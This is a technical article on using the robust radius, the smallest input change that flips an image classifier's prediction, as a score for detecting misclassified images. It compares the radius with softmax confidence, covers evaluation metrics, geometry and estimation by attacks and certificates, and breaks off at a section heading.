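# Robust radius as a confidence score for detecting misclassified images

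## Confidence scores and how they are judged

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Its robust radius at a picture is the size of the smallest change to that picture that changes the label. The radius comes mostly from the study of adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause an error, where it measures how hard a classifier is to fool. Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, compute the radius for each prediction and treat a small value as a sign that the prediction is probably wrong.

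Such a warning is useful when somebody can act on it, such as a doctor who can look at a scan again. But a classifier already produces a confidence score, the softmax probability, without extra computation. The radius is worth computing only if it detects errors better than the softmax probability does, and whether it does depends partly on how detection is measured.

### Pixels, logits and boundaries

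To a classifier, a picture is a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. One image is therefore a vector x of 3,072 numbers, which practitioners usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The network turns x into K raw scores, one for each class. These are the logits, f₁(x), …, f_K(x), and the predicted class ŷ(x) is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

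pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits. The logit margin is the highest logit minus the second highest. The top class has about 2.7 times the probability of the runner-up when the margin is 1, and about 22,000 times when it is 10.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest logit. It divides the 3,072-dimensional space of images into regions, each with a single predicted class.

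### The robust radius

A perturbation δ is a vector of the same length as x, and adding it gives the altered picture x + δ. There are two common ways to measure its size. The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), is ordinary straight-line distance in d dimensions. The L∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single number. Raising all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.001 gives an L∞ norm of 0.001 and an L2 norm of about 0.055. A perturbation with the same L2 norm that changes only one colour value of one pixel has an L∞ norm of about 0.055, which is about 55 times larger. A radius therefore means little without its norm, and the two norms can rank the same pictures differently.

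Once the norm is fixed, the robust radius is

ρ(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : ŷ(x + δ) ≠ ŷ(x) }

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, give this definition with the L2 norm and call it the robustness radius. Yan and Weng use the L∞ norm. The definition uses an infimum ("inf") because there may be no nearest point that changes the prediction. Two classes tie exactly on the boundary, and the tie-breaking rule may still return the original class there. Points that change the prediction then lie beyond the boundary but can be arbitrarily close to it, so the infimum is the distance to the boundary. Wang and colleagues also require the altered input to be legitimate, which for images means that every value stays between 0 and 1. The formula in *RAT* has no such restriction, so the radius it defines can be smaller than it would be with the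 restriction, but never larger.

The definition of robust radius does not use the true label. It compares the classifier's prediction at x with its predictions at nearby points, so wrong predictions have a radius too. The radius can therefore serve as a warning at prediction time, when the true label is unknown. For the same reason, a large radius guarantees only that the prediction is stable. A classifier that returns "cat" for every input has an infinite radius everywhere, even on the images of trucks it misclassifies. Wang and colleagues use a separate term, astuteness, for the share of examples on which a classifier is correct and has a radius of at least r. Any link between radius and correctness must come from where the decision boundaries of real networks lie. Yan and Weng start from the intuition that inputs near a boundary deserve less confidence.

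### Accepting and rejecting predictions

Misclassification detection uses a confidence score C(x) and a threshold τ. The user accepts the prediction if C(x) ≥ τ and otherwise rejects it, perhaps passing the image to a person. The share of images accepted is the coverage, and the error rate among them is the selective risk. Raising the threshold lowers the coverage and, if misclassified images tend to score lower, also lowers the risk. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) reports results on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The network was wrong on about 29% of all test images, but on only about 6% of the half with the highest softmax confidence.

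Choosing τ requires labelled data. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with 7.08% test error and then used 1,000 further labelled images to find thresholds that would keep the selective risk below 5% with high statistical confidence. With a score based on the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread over the classes, 84.82% of the test images were accepted, and 2.05% of those were misclassified. The observed risk was well below the target because the statistical bound is conservative by design. A radius would need the same procedure, since a user can't decide from a distance of 0.001 alone whether to accept a prediction.

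### The softmax baseline and overconfidence

The baseline score for error detection is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability the network assigns to its predicted class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and Yan and Weng call it maximum softmax response (MSR). It requires no computation beyond the prediction itself. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) point out in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that inputs with low softmax confidence lie near a decision boundary in the space of the network's final-layer activations. The robust radius instead measures distance to a decision boundary in pixel space, before the network transforms the image.

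MSP has a poor reputation because networks are often overconfident, meaning they assign probabilities higher than their accuracy warrants. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that their CIFAR-10 network gave its wrong predictions an average probability of 80%. The figure was 86% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the digit classifier gave its predictions on random noise a probability of 91%. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the deep network's confidence was well above it. They suggest that once a network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, training can still reduce the loss by pushing the probabilities closer to one, and a large network has enough capacity to keep doing this.

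Later measurements are more mixed. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper about stopping others from copying a model through its outputs, reports a median top probability above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10. It also reports that a minority of inputs, between 2.4% and 13.4% depending on the dataset, had a margin below one log-unit. But *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet, a benchmark of a thousand classes. They were right more often than their probabilities implied. Overconfidence is thus common, especially on small benchmarks, but it is not a fixed property of neural networks.

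### Ranking and calibration

How much overconfidence matters depends on what the score is used for. Calibration concerns whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. Among 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. Ranking concerns only whether wrong predictions tend to get lower scores than right ones. Geifman and colleagues treat calibration and ranking as separate tasks, and ranking is the one that matters for detecting misclassifications.

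A poorly calibrated score can still rank predictions well. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 network had an average MSP of 80% on its errors, yet a random correct prediction had a higher MSP than a random wrong one 93% of the time. If a network inflated all its MSPs but kept them in the same order, a higher threshold would detect errors as well as before. Detection suffers when errors score higher than correct predictions, so overconfidence alone is a weak argument for replacing MSP.

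Repairing calibration does not necessarily improve the ranking either. Temperature scaling, a popular repair, divides all logits by one constant T chosen on held-out data. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted classes don't change, but the order of images by MSP can. Suppose one image has probabilities 0.60 and 0.40 for two classes and almost nothing elsewhere, while another has 0.58 for one class and 0.06 for each of seven others. MSP ranks the first image higher. Setting T to one half squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which reverses the order by raising the top probability to 0.69 for the first image and 0.93 for the second. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested many such repairs in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* and found most of them useless or harmful for detecting errors. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports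 similar harm on ImageNet.

The radius ρ is a distance, so by itself it can only be used to rank predictions. Converting it to a probability requires labelled examples. One option is Platt scaling, which Guo and colleagues describe for ordinary classifier outputs. Here it would fit the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−(aρ + b))) to predictions known to be right or wrong. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, would also work. If a is positive, Platt scaling preserves the order of the radii, so it makes the score easier to interpret but no better at finding errors.

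### Three measures of ranking

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The curve plots the share of correct predictions that score above a threshold against the share of wrong predictions that do, as the threshold varies. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

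FPR95 measures performance at a single, demanding threshold. Yan and Weng set the threshold to reject 95% of the errors, and FPR95 is the share of correct predictions that this threshold also rejects, so lower is better. The name stands for the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, but papers differ on whether a "positive" is an error or a correct prediction. Swapping the two leaves AUROC unchanged but gives a different FPR95.

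AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, averages over all thresholds. One accepts predictions one at a time, starting with the highest score, and after each acceptance notes the error rate Rₖ among the k accepted so far. In the version of Geifman and colleagues, for N predictions without tied scores,

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

Lower is again better, and papers often multiply the result by 1,000 to make it readable.

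Take ten predictions in ascending order of score: wrong, right, right, wrong, then six right. There are eight correct predictions and two errors, which makes 16 pairs. All eight correct predictions outscore the lowest error, and six of them outscore the other one. AUROC is therefore 14/16, or 0.875. For AURC one starts from the top of the list:

| Accepted so far | Last prediction added | Errors so far | Error rate |
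|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | right each time | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | wrong | 1 | 0.143 |
| 8 | right | 1 | 0.125 |
| 9 | right | 1 | 0.111 |
| 10 | wrong | 2 | 0.200 |

The error rates add up to 0.579, and dividing by ten gives an AURC of about 0.058. A perfect ordering of these ten predictions would give 0.031, and random orderings would average 0.2, the plain error rate. Some software joins the points of the curve with straight lines, as does the formula in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022). This gives 0.048 here, but the difference is negligible on a test set of thousands of images.

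FPR95 on the same list is 25%, because catching both errors also means rejecting two of the eight correct predictions. FPR95 can depend on very few cases. One of the networks in *RAT* had an accuracy of 97.60% on CIFAR-10, which leaves roughly 190 errors among 8,000 test images, so the threshold depends on the ten or so errors with the highest scores. Yan and Weng report an FPR95 of 33.76% for MSP on that network, with a standard deviation of 19.56 points over three runs.

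### Why the classifier's accuracy matters

AURC mixes the quality of the ranking with the accuracy of the classifier. Even a perfect score has to accept the errors eventually, and Geifman and colleagues work out what that costs. For a classifier with error rate r, the lowest possible AURC is approximately

r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

With perfect ranking, AURC is 0.0013 at 5% error and 0.0215 at 20% error, about seventeen times as much. A training method that reduces the number of mistakes will therefore usually improve AURC, even if the score ranks the remaining mistakes no better than before.

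Switching to AUROC does not solve the problem. Jaeger and colleagues argue that retraining a classifier changes which predictions are wrong, so each classifier is in effect given a different test. If retraining made the prediction with the second-lowest score in the example above wrong and changed nothing else, accuracy would fall from 80% to 70%, but AUROC would rise from 0.875 to 0.952, because the new error has a low score and is easy to catch. AURC would worsen from 0.058 to 0.079, as it should. For this reason Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC as the main measure. In their large comparison of confidence scores, plain MSP was the best method overall.

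Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC puts too much weight on errors with very high confidence. Such an error enters the average when few predictions have been counted, so it raises the error rate more. Among 10,000 predictions, an error in first place adds about fourteen times as much to AURC as an error halfway down the list. In one case on CIFAR-10, they found that the system with lower accuracy and worse ranking got the better AURC, because the other system had made a few confident errors. The images it got wrong were ambiguous or mislabelled. Mislabelling could affect the radius as well, since a mislabelled image that the network recognises correctly, and far from any boundary, will count as a confident error.

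Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the size of the whole test set, where AURC divides by the number accepted so far. An error in first place then counts only twice as much as one halfway down. The measure also splits neatly into two parts:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

where acc is the accuracy. In the ten-prediction example each part comes to 0.02, so half of the total of 0.04 reflects imperfect ranking and half reflects the error rate itself. When Traub and colleagues replaced AURC with AUGRC, the top three of 13 scoring methods changed on five of six datasets. Most work on the radius reports AURC or AUROC, so small differences in either deserve some caution.

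The cleanest test of the radius keeps one trained classifier and changes only the confidence score. Both scores are then judged on the same errors, so any difference in the results comes from how they order the images. Scores that perform similarly can still take many labels to tell apart. In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, Kuboyama (2026) compared confidence scores for pretrained image classifiers and found that identifying the best one by AUGRC with certainty required between 68% and 91% of 10,000 labels. When a study also retrains the network, as Yan and Weng do for their main results, a lower AURC can come from fewer errors or from a better ordering. Telling which requires the accuracy figures and a comparison of scores on the same network.

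## What geometry predicts about distance and error

For a linear classifier, the robust radius has an exact formula, and with two classes it ranks images in the same order as maximum softmax probability (MSP). The rankings can differ when there are more classes or the network is nonlinear. Whether this difference helps to find errors depends on where the classifier's mistakes lie relative to its decision boundary.

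### The radius of a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, fₖ(x) = wₖ · x + bₖ. Take the predicted class ŷ and one rival class j. The gap between their logits is

gⱼ(x) = f_ŷ(x) − fⱼ(x) = (w_ŷ − wⱼ) · x + (b_ŷ − bⱼ)

A perturbation δ changes this gap by (w_ŷ − wⱼ) · δ. The rival class ties with the predicted class when the gap reaches zero, so the radius depends on how much a perturbation of a given size can shrink the gap.

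Under the L∞ norm, every value may move by up to ε. The most damaging choice moves each one by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the gap, which then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weight differences. Under L2 the most damaging perturbation points straight against the vector of weight differences, and the gap falls by ε times that vector's ordinary length. The name for this fastest rate is the dual norm, written ‖·‖\*. The dual of L∞ is the L1 norm, which adds up absolute values, and L2 is its own dual. A perturbation smaller than the gap divided by the dual norm cannot close the gap, and one of exactly that size can. The radius is the smallest such distance over all the rivals:

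ρ(x) = min over j ≠ ŷ of gⱼ(x) / ‖w_ŷ − wⱼ‖\*

This formula ignores the limits on pixel values. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) applies the same formula to the last layer of a deep network, which is linear in the features that the earlier layers compute.

With two classes there is only one weight difference, so the radius is the logit gap divided by the same constant for every image. MSP is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)). Both increase with the gap, so they rank any set of images in the same order and have the same AUROC, AURC and FPR95.

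Once there is a third class, radius and MSP can rank images differently. Suppose a linear classifier predicts "cat" for two images, and the dual norm of the weight difference is 1 between cat and dog but 10 between cat and truck. The first image has a logit gap of 2 to dog and 5 to truck, so its distances to the two boundaries are 2 and 0.5, and its radius is 0.5. The second image has gaps of 1 and 8, so its distances are 1 and 0.8, and its radius is 0.8. The second image has the larger radius, but its MSP is lower, at 0.73 compared with 0.88 for the first. The truck logit is so far below the cat logit on both images that it hardly affects the softmax probability, but a small perturbation can close the gap.

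If all the weight differences had the same dual norm, the radius would be the logit margin divided by a constant, as Ngnawé and colleagues point out for the last layer. MSP could still rank images differently, because it depends on the logits of all the classes, while the margin depends only on the top two. In the earlier temperature scaling example, the image with the higher MSP (0.60 against 0.58) has the smaller logit margin (0.41 against 2.27). Some of the difference between the radius and MSP is therefore a difference between the logit margin and MSP, and the logit margin can be computed without computing a distance.

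### Gap and slope in a nonlinear network

Many image networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, describe the consequence: such a network cuts the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided pieces and is linear, up to a constant, on each of them. Inside one piece the formula above applies, with the gradient of the gap in place of the weight difference. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, prove that it gives the exact L2 radius if the piece around x extends at least as far as the nearest boundary. They add that real networks typically violate this condition. The formula is then a first-order approximation:

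ρ(x) ≈ min over j ≠ ŷ of gⱼ(x) / ‖∇gⱼ(x)‖\*

In words, the radius is roughly the logit gap divided by the local slope. Unlike the divisor in a two-class linear classifier, the slope varies from image to image, so the radius and MSP can disagree even with two classes:

| Input | Logit gap | Local slope | Radius | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3,000 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| B | 3 | 600 | 0.005 | 0.953 |

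MSP ranks A as the safer prediction, while the radius ranks B as safer. Under L∞, A's slope of 3,000 is a sum over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, so each value contributes only about 1 on average. Changing every value by 0.001 in the worst direction reduces A's gap by 3 and B's by only 0.6.

This arithmetic doesn't show which of the two predictions is more likely to be wrong. If errors tend to occur where the network is steep, the radius contains information about them that the gap lacks. If slope is unrelated to correctness among images with the same gap, dividing by it only adds noise to the ranking. A network could also be steeper on the images it gets right, in which case the radius would do worse than the gap. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove a related condition under which scores based on mild image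 changes, such as blur and noise, are redundant.

Another criticism of MSP is that it saturates. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) argues that softmax probabilities flatten out quickly away from the boundary and so lose information about how difficult an image is. Doubling A's gap to 12 would indeed raise its MSP only from 0.998 to 0.999994, while its radius would double if the slope stayed constant. But the flattening doesn't change the order of the images as long as MSP keeps rising. Ties appear only when MSP rounds to exactly 1, which happens at a gap of about 17 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The logit margin avoids those ties without extra computation, so saturation is a weak reason to measure distances. The same paper treats the distance to the boundary as proportional to the largest logit. This can't be true in general, because adding a positive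 constant to every logit raises the largest one without moving the boundary.

### What rescaling changes

Temperature scaling multiplies every logit by the same positive constant, which changes no predicted class and therefore no exact radius. The first-order formula also gives the same result, because the constant multiplies both the gap and the slope and cancels. MSP does change. In the example, halving the logits lowers A's MSP from 0.998 to 0.953 and B's from 0.953 to 0.818. A still ranks above B, and scaling preserves the order of MSP scores in general, at least with two classes.

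Like the radius, however, logit margins rank images the same way whatever the overall scale of the logits, because rescaling multiplies every margin by the same factor. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) recommends margin-based scores partly for this reason.

Only the exact radius is unaffected when a network scales its logits unevenly across images. Suppose the logits are multiplied by 5 near some images and by 0.5 near others. Predictions don't change anywhere, so every radius stays the same, but the logit margins and softmax probabilities can end up in almost any order. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect the exact radius to provide information that the outputs lack.

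Unlike the radius itself, the first-order estimate can change when the score is multiplied by an uneven factor, because the factor alters the slope differently from the gap. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) gives an example. Two equally common classes form round Gaussian clouds of the same spread, and r is the signed distance from the plane midway between their centres. Ideal training with the usual cross-entropy loss produces a logit αr, whose slope is constant. Ideal training with squared error on targets of ±1 produces the score tanh(αr/2), which has the same boundary but is steepest there and flattens out on either side. An image at distance 3/α has a radius of 3/α under both classifiers, but the first-order formula gives 3/α for the cross-entropy logit and about 10/α for the squared-error score. The estimate still ranks images correctly in this example because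 its error grows steadily with distance, but this is not guaranteed in a deep network.

### From distance to error

Since the radius ignores the true label, only an argument about boundaries can connect it to error. Spelled out, the intuition behind Yan and Weng's score has three steps:

1. Training places the learned boundary close to the true one, which separates images by their correct labels.
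2. The classifier is wrong only in the region between the two boundaries, and that region is thin because they are close together.
3. An image in a thin region next to the learned boundary has a small radius.

Errors can have small radii even if the classifier's boundaries don't fully match the true ones. Suppose a picture shows a cat and the classifier returns "dog". The picture's radius is at most the distance to the nearest picture for which the classifier returns "cat". If the classifier returns the true class somewhere near each misclassified picture, every error has a small radius, however badly the boundaries are aligned elsewhere.

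The argument is incomplete for detection, though, because it puts an upper limit on the radii of wrong predictions but doesn't show that correct predictions have larger radii on the whole. If images lie evenly along a line from −1 to 1, with the true boundary at 0 and the learned one at 0.1, the classifier is wrong between 0 and 0.1, on 5% of images. These images all have a radius below 0.1, but so do the correctly classified images between 0.1 and 0.2. Flagging every radius below 0.1 therefore catches all the errors, but half of the flagged predictions are correct. The ranking is still very good, with an AUROC of about 0.97, because most correct predictions lie well away from the learned boundary.

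For the Gaussian clouds in *Dynamics to decision*, distance from the boundary determines the chance of error exactly. Panahi and colleagues show that the true probability of the positive class is 1 / (1 + exp(−αr)), where r is the signed distance from the boundary and α is the distance between the two centres divided by the squared spread σ². An optimal classifier therefore errs with probability 1 / (1 + exp(αρ)) on images at radius ρ. If the centres are 4σ apart, the chance of error is 2.3% overall, but 50% at the boundary, 12% at a radius of σ/2 and 1.8% at a radius of σ.

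In that model, MSP is the exact probability that the prediction is right, and it ranks the images in the same order as the radius. The radius therefore adds no information to MSP in the case that best supports the geometric argument. Even for non-Gaussian data, if a network's softmax outputs equalled the true class probabilities, no score computed from the image could rank its predictions better than MSP on average. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) reaches a similar result using likelihood-ratio test theory, under assumptions about the softmax outputs. The radius can beat MSP only where the network's probabilities are wrong but its decision boundaries are still informative.

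### Where the argument breaks down

An image deep inside the wrong class's region is a counterexample to the claim that the region of errors is thin. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, describe a toy task in which such an image is easy to build. Each picture has d pixels and shows one vertical or one horizontal line. Pictures with a vertical line have a small amount a added to every pixel, and pictures with a horizontal line have a subtracted. A linear classifier that ignores the line and adds up the brightness gets every picture right, with an L2 radius of √d × a each time. But if a vertical-line picture is darkened by 4a at every pixel, the classifier returns "horizontal" with a radius of 3√d × a, three times the radius for the original pictures. The learned rule matches the true one on all the original pictures, so they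 can't show how the two rules differ elsewhere.

Real networks may make errors of this type. On a set of retinal scans, Kalita and Singh found many "stable but wrong" predictions, in which an incorrect label survived mild rotation, blur, noise and similar changes. Retraining the whole network did not remove the pattern. Part of it came from a difference in class frequencies between the training and test sets, and correcting for that closed about 40% of the gap between the models' accuracy and their consistency. The radii may still have been small, since a worst-case perturbation can be far smaller than a mild blur.

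Mislabelled test images that the network recognises correctly also count as errors, but they don't have small radii. Suppose a tenth of the counted errors are labelling mistakes whose radii are distributed like those of correct predictions. Even a perfect detector of genuine errors would then have an AUROC of only 0.95, because it would rank a mislabelled image as less confident than a correct prediction only half the time. Labelling mistakes can make up a larger share of the counted errors on very accurate networks, where genuine errors are rare. They affect MSP in much the same way, so they obscure the difference between the two scores more than they favour either.

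Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, show a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. If pictures like it are sometimes of cats and sometimes of dogs, the two classes overlap and no boundary separates them perfectly. Every classifier then makes some mistakes, and the lowest achievable error rate is called the Bayes error. A good network should put the photograph near its boundary between cat and dog. If its prediction happens to be right, the small radius counts as a false alarm, though the warning was reasonable because about half of such predictions are wrong. The worse outcome is a network that relies on some detail of the fur and places the photograph far from the boundary. This can happen because an image that is ambiguous to a person isn't necessarily close to the boundary in pixel space.

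Finally, an input far from all the training data can have both an MSP close to 1 and a very large radius. Hein and colleagues prove that for almost any input x to a ReLU network, multiplying x by a larger and larger number drives the softmax confidence towards 1, under a mild condition on the weights. This happens because the scaled input eventually stays inside a single linear piece. From there on, the logit gaps grow in proportion to the scale while the slope stays fixed, so the radius given by the first-order formula grows in proportion too. The exact radius does the same in almost every direction, because the edges of the piece also move farther away.

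Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. But they found that networks gave high confidence to some photographs and noise patterns within those bounds, and they trained networks to be less certain about them. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class whose probability exceeds those of the other classes far from the data.

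The radius can fail even where MSP works. Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bell-shaped bumps centred on training points. Far from all the bumps, the logits are nearly equal and the confidence falls to about 1/K, as it should. But the nearest bump still decides which logit is slightly ahead, and in most directions the region where that bump is nearest widens with distance. The predicted class is then very stable, so the radius is large even though the network has almost no preference between classes.

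### Small radii in high dimension

In spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, nearly every image can be within 0.002 of a boundary, so a robust radius that small doesn't necessarily mean an image is unusually close to another class. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this effect in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using artificial data where they could calculate everything. Each point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to determine which one.

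A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. However, a search that moved points along the inner sphere found misclassified points at an average L2 distance of 0.18 from their starting points. For comparison, the closest two among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The explanation starts from the fact that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's area lies close to its equator, whichever direction is chosen as the pole. On the unit sphere in n dimensions, the positions of random points along any direction have a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.045 when n is 500. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. The errors are as far as possible from the other points when they form a single cap around one pole. But a cap that holds 1% of the area begins only about 0.10 above the equator, so typical points are still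 only about 0.10 away from it.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that, for any model, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where p is the accuracy on the inner sphere, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions this expression is 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and 0.21 at one in a million, so it only roughly doubles when the error rate falls by a factor of ten thousand. The trained networks came close to the bound.

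Robust radius can still rank predictions usefully when all the radii are small. In the cap example, the boundary is a flat plane cutting the sphere, so distances to it are easy to compute. The average radius is about 0.105 for correct predictions and 0.015 for wrong ones, a sevenfold difference, and the AUROC is about 0.98. But a very small radius may be normal for a correct prediction, which is another reason to set the threshold from labelled examples.

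A tiny radius also doesn't imply that ordinary noise would change the prediction. For linear classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues show that the tolerance to random noise exceeds the tolerance to worst-case perturbations by a factor proportional to √d, and √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. The effects of random changes to different pixels mostly cancel, whereas the changes in a worst-case perturbation all push the classifier's output in the same direction.

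It is uncertain how much of this carries over to photographs. For MNIST digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that covers 1% of the data and lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance from the images to its errors was only 1.3. A small error rate on digits therefore does not force radii to be this small, and something about how networks learn must account for the rest. Adversarial training, which trains on perturbed images, can enlarge radii without lowering the error rate.

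### Vulnerable and wrong predictions

Researchers who study adversarial examples usually choose a perturbation size and check which predictions an attacker could change within it. A prediction is vulnerable if its radius is at most that size, whether or not it is correct. Treating vulnerable predictions as probably wrong causes many false alarms.

A CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, shows how many. Ngnawé and colleagues list its accuracy as 84.92% and its robust accuracy as 53.08% at an L∞ size of 8/255, or about 0.031. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that attacks of this size fail to change. On the 10,000 test images this gives the following counts:

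| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radius above 8/255 | 5,308 | at least 0 |
| Radius at most 8/255 | 3,184 | at most 1,508 |

Suppose a user flags every vulnerable prediction. In the best case, all 1,508 errors are vulnerable and get flagged, but only 32% of the 4,692 flagged predictions are wrong. If half of the errors had radii above 8/255, only 19% of the flagged predictions would be wrong. Attacks may also have missed some vulnerable images among the 5,308, and flagging those would only add false alarms.

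Ngnawé and colleagues write that a score for detecting vulnerable predictions cannot be used to tell whether a prediction is incorrect, because a vulnerable image could be on either side of the boundary. This is right for a single image but too strong for groups of images. Flagging images at random from this test set would give a precision of 15%, so in the best case, flagging vulnerable images slightly more than doubles the chance of finding an error. The 8/255 threshold is also not a natural choice for finding errors, since it reflects how large a perturbation researchers want to defend against. A lower threshold would flag fewer images and might have a higher precision, depending on how the radii of right and wrong predictions are distributed below 8/255, which cannot be determined from the two accuracy figures.

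Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, formalize the separation for two classes. They compare a classifier's error rate under attack with the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve without attacks. The difference is at least half the sum of two quantities and at most the full sum. The first is the classifier's error rate without attacks, minus that same minimum. The second is the probability that an image is vulnerable, which doesn't depend on the labels and so counts right and wrong predictions alike. Either quantity can be large while the other is zero. The brightness classifier in the line-drawing task makes no errors, yet all its predictions are vulnerable if *a* is small enough. A constant classifier has no vulnerable predictions but may be wrong half the time.

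On networks without adversarial training, a threshold of 8/255 is useless for finding errors. The median L∞ radius of correct predictions on one such network in *RAT* was about 0.0009, some 35 times smaller than that threshold. Nearly every prediction is vulnerable at 8/255, so flagging all vulnerable predictions has a precision close to the network's error rate. Any useful threshold for such a network must be far below the perturbation sizes common in security research, so an estimate of the radius must rank images correctly at distances of 0.001 or less.

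## Measuring the radius with attacks and certificates

Computing the exact robust radius for a large network takes too much computation, so in practice every radius is an estimate or a bound. An attack searches for a small perturbation that changes the predicted class, and if it finds one, the radius is at most the size of that perturbation. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the class, so the radius is at least that size.

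### Why exact computation fails

A ReLU network is linear on each of its pieces, and finding the nearest tie between two classes within a single piece is a routine optimisation problem. But the nearest boundary can lie in a different piece from the image, and there can be too many pieces to search. Each ReLU unit is either active or zero, so a network with m units can have up to 2ᵐ pieces. Croce and Hein (2019) note in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that finding the nearest boundary is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

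Complete verifiers can still find the radius on small networks. Given enough time, a complete verifier always determines correctly whether any perturbation up to a given size ε changes the label. One approach rewrites the network as a mixed-integer program, in which variables restricted to 0 or 1 record which ReLU units are active, and a solver rules out many combinations of active units at once. Repeating the test with different values of ε narrows the range that contains the radius. If the radius is known to lie between 0 and 0.01, seven tests, each halving the range, narrow it to less than 0.0001.

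Complete verification takes too much computation for large, normally trained networks, according to Croce and Hein. Incomplete verifiers need less because they only bound the values each unit can take, but they may be inconclusive. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, write that most incomplete verifiers also handle only fully connected or fairly small convolutional networks. They describe newer tools as more scalable, such as β-CROWN, which splits the problem according to the sign of a unit's input.

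### What a bound establishes

Suppose an attack changes an image's label with a perturbation of size 0.0012, and a certificate covers all perturbations up to 0.0003. The radius is then between 0.0003 and 0.0012. A failed attack would not have raised the lower bound, because a better attack might have succeeded. A weak certificate doesn't show that a small perturbation can change the label. We can be certain that one image has a smaller radius than another only if an upper bound for the first is below a lower bound for the second.

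Attacks also need a small adjustment before they can serve as confidence scores. Security researchers usually want to know how far a correct prediction is from becoming wrong, so *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines the distance as the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the prediction differ from the true label. An image that the network already misclassifies then has a distance of zero. Used as a confidence score, this distance would have an AUROC of 1, but only because it uses the labels. The attack must instead look for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class.

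### DeepFool

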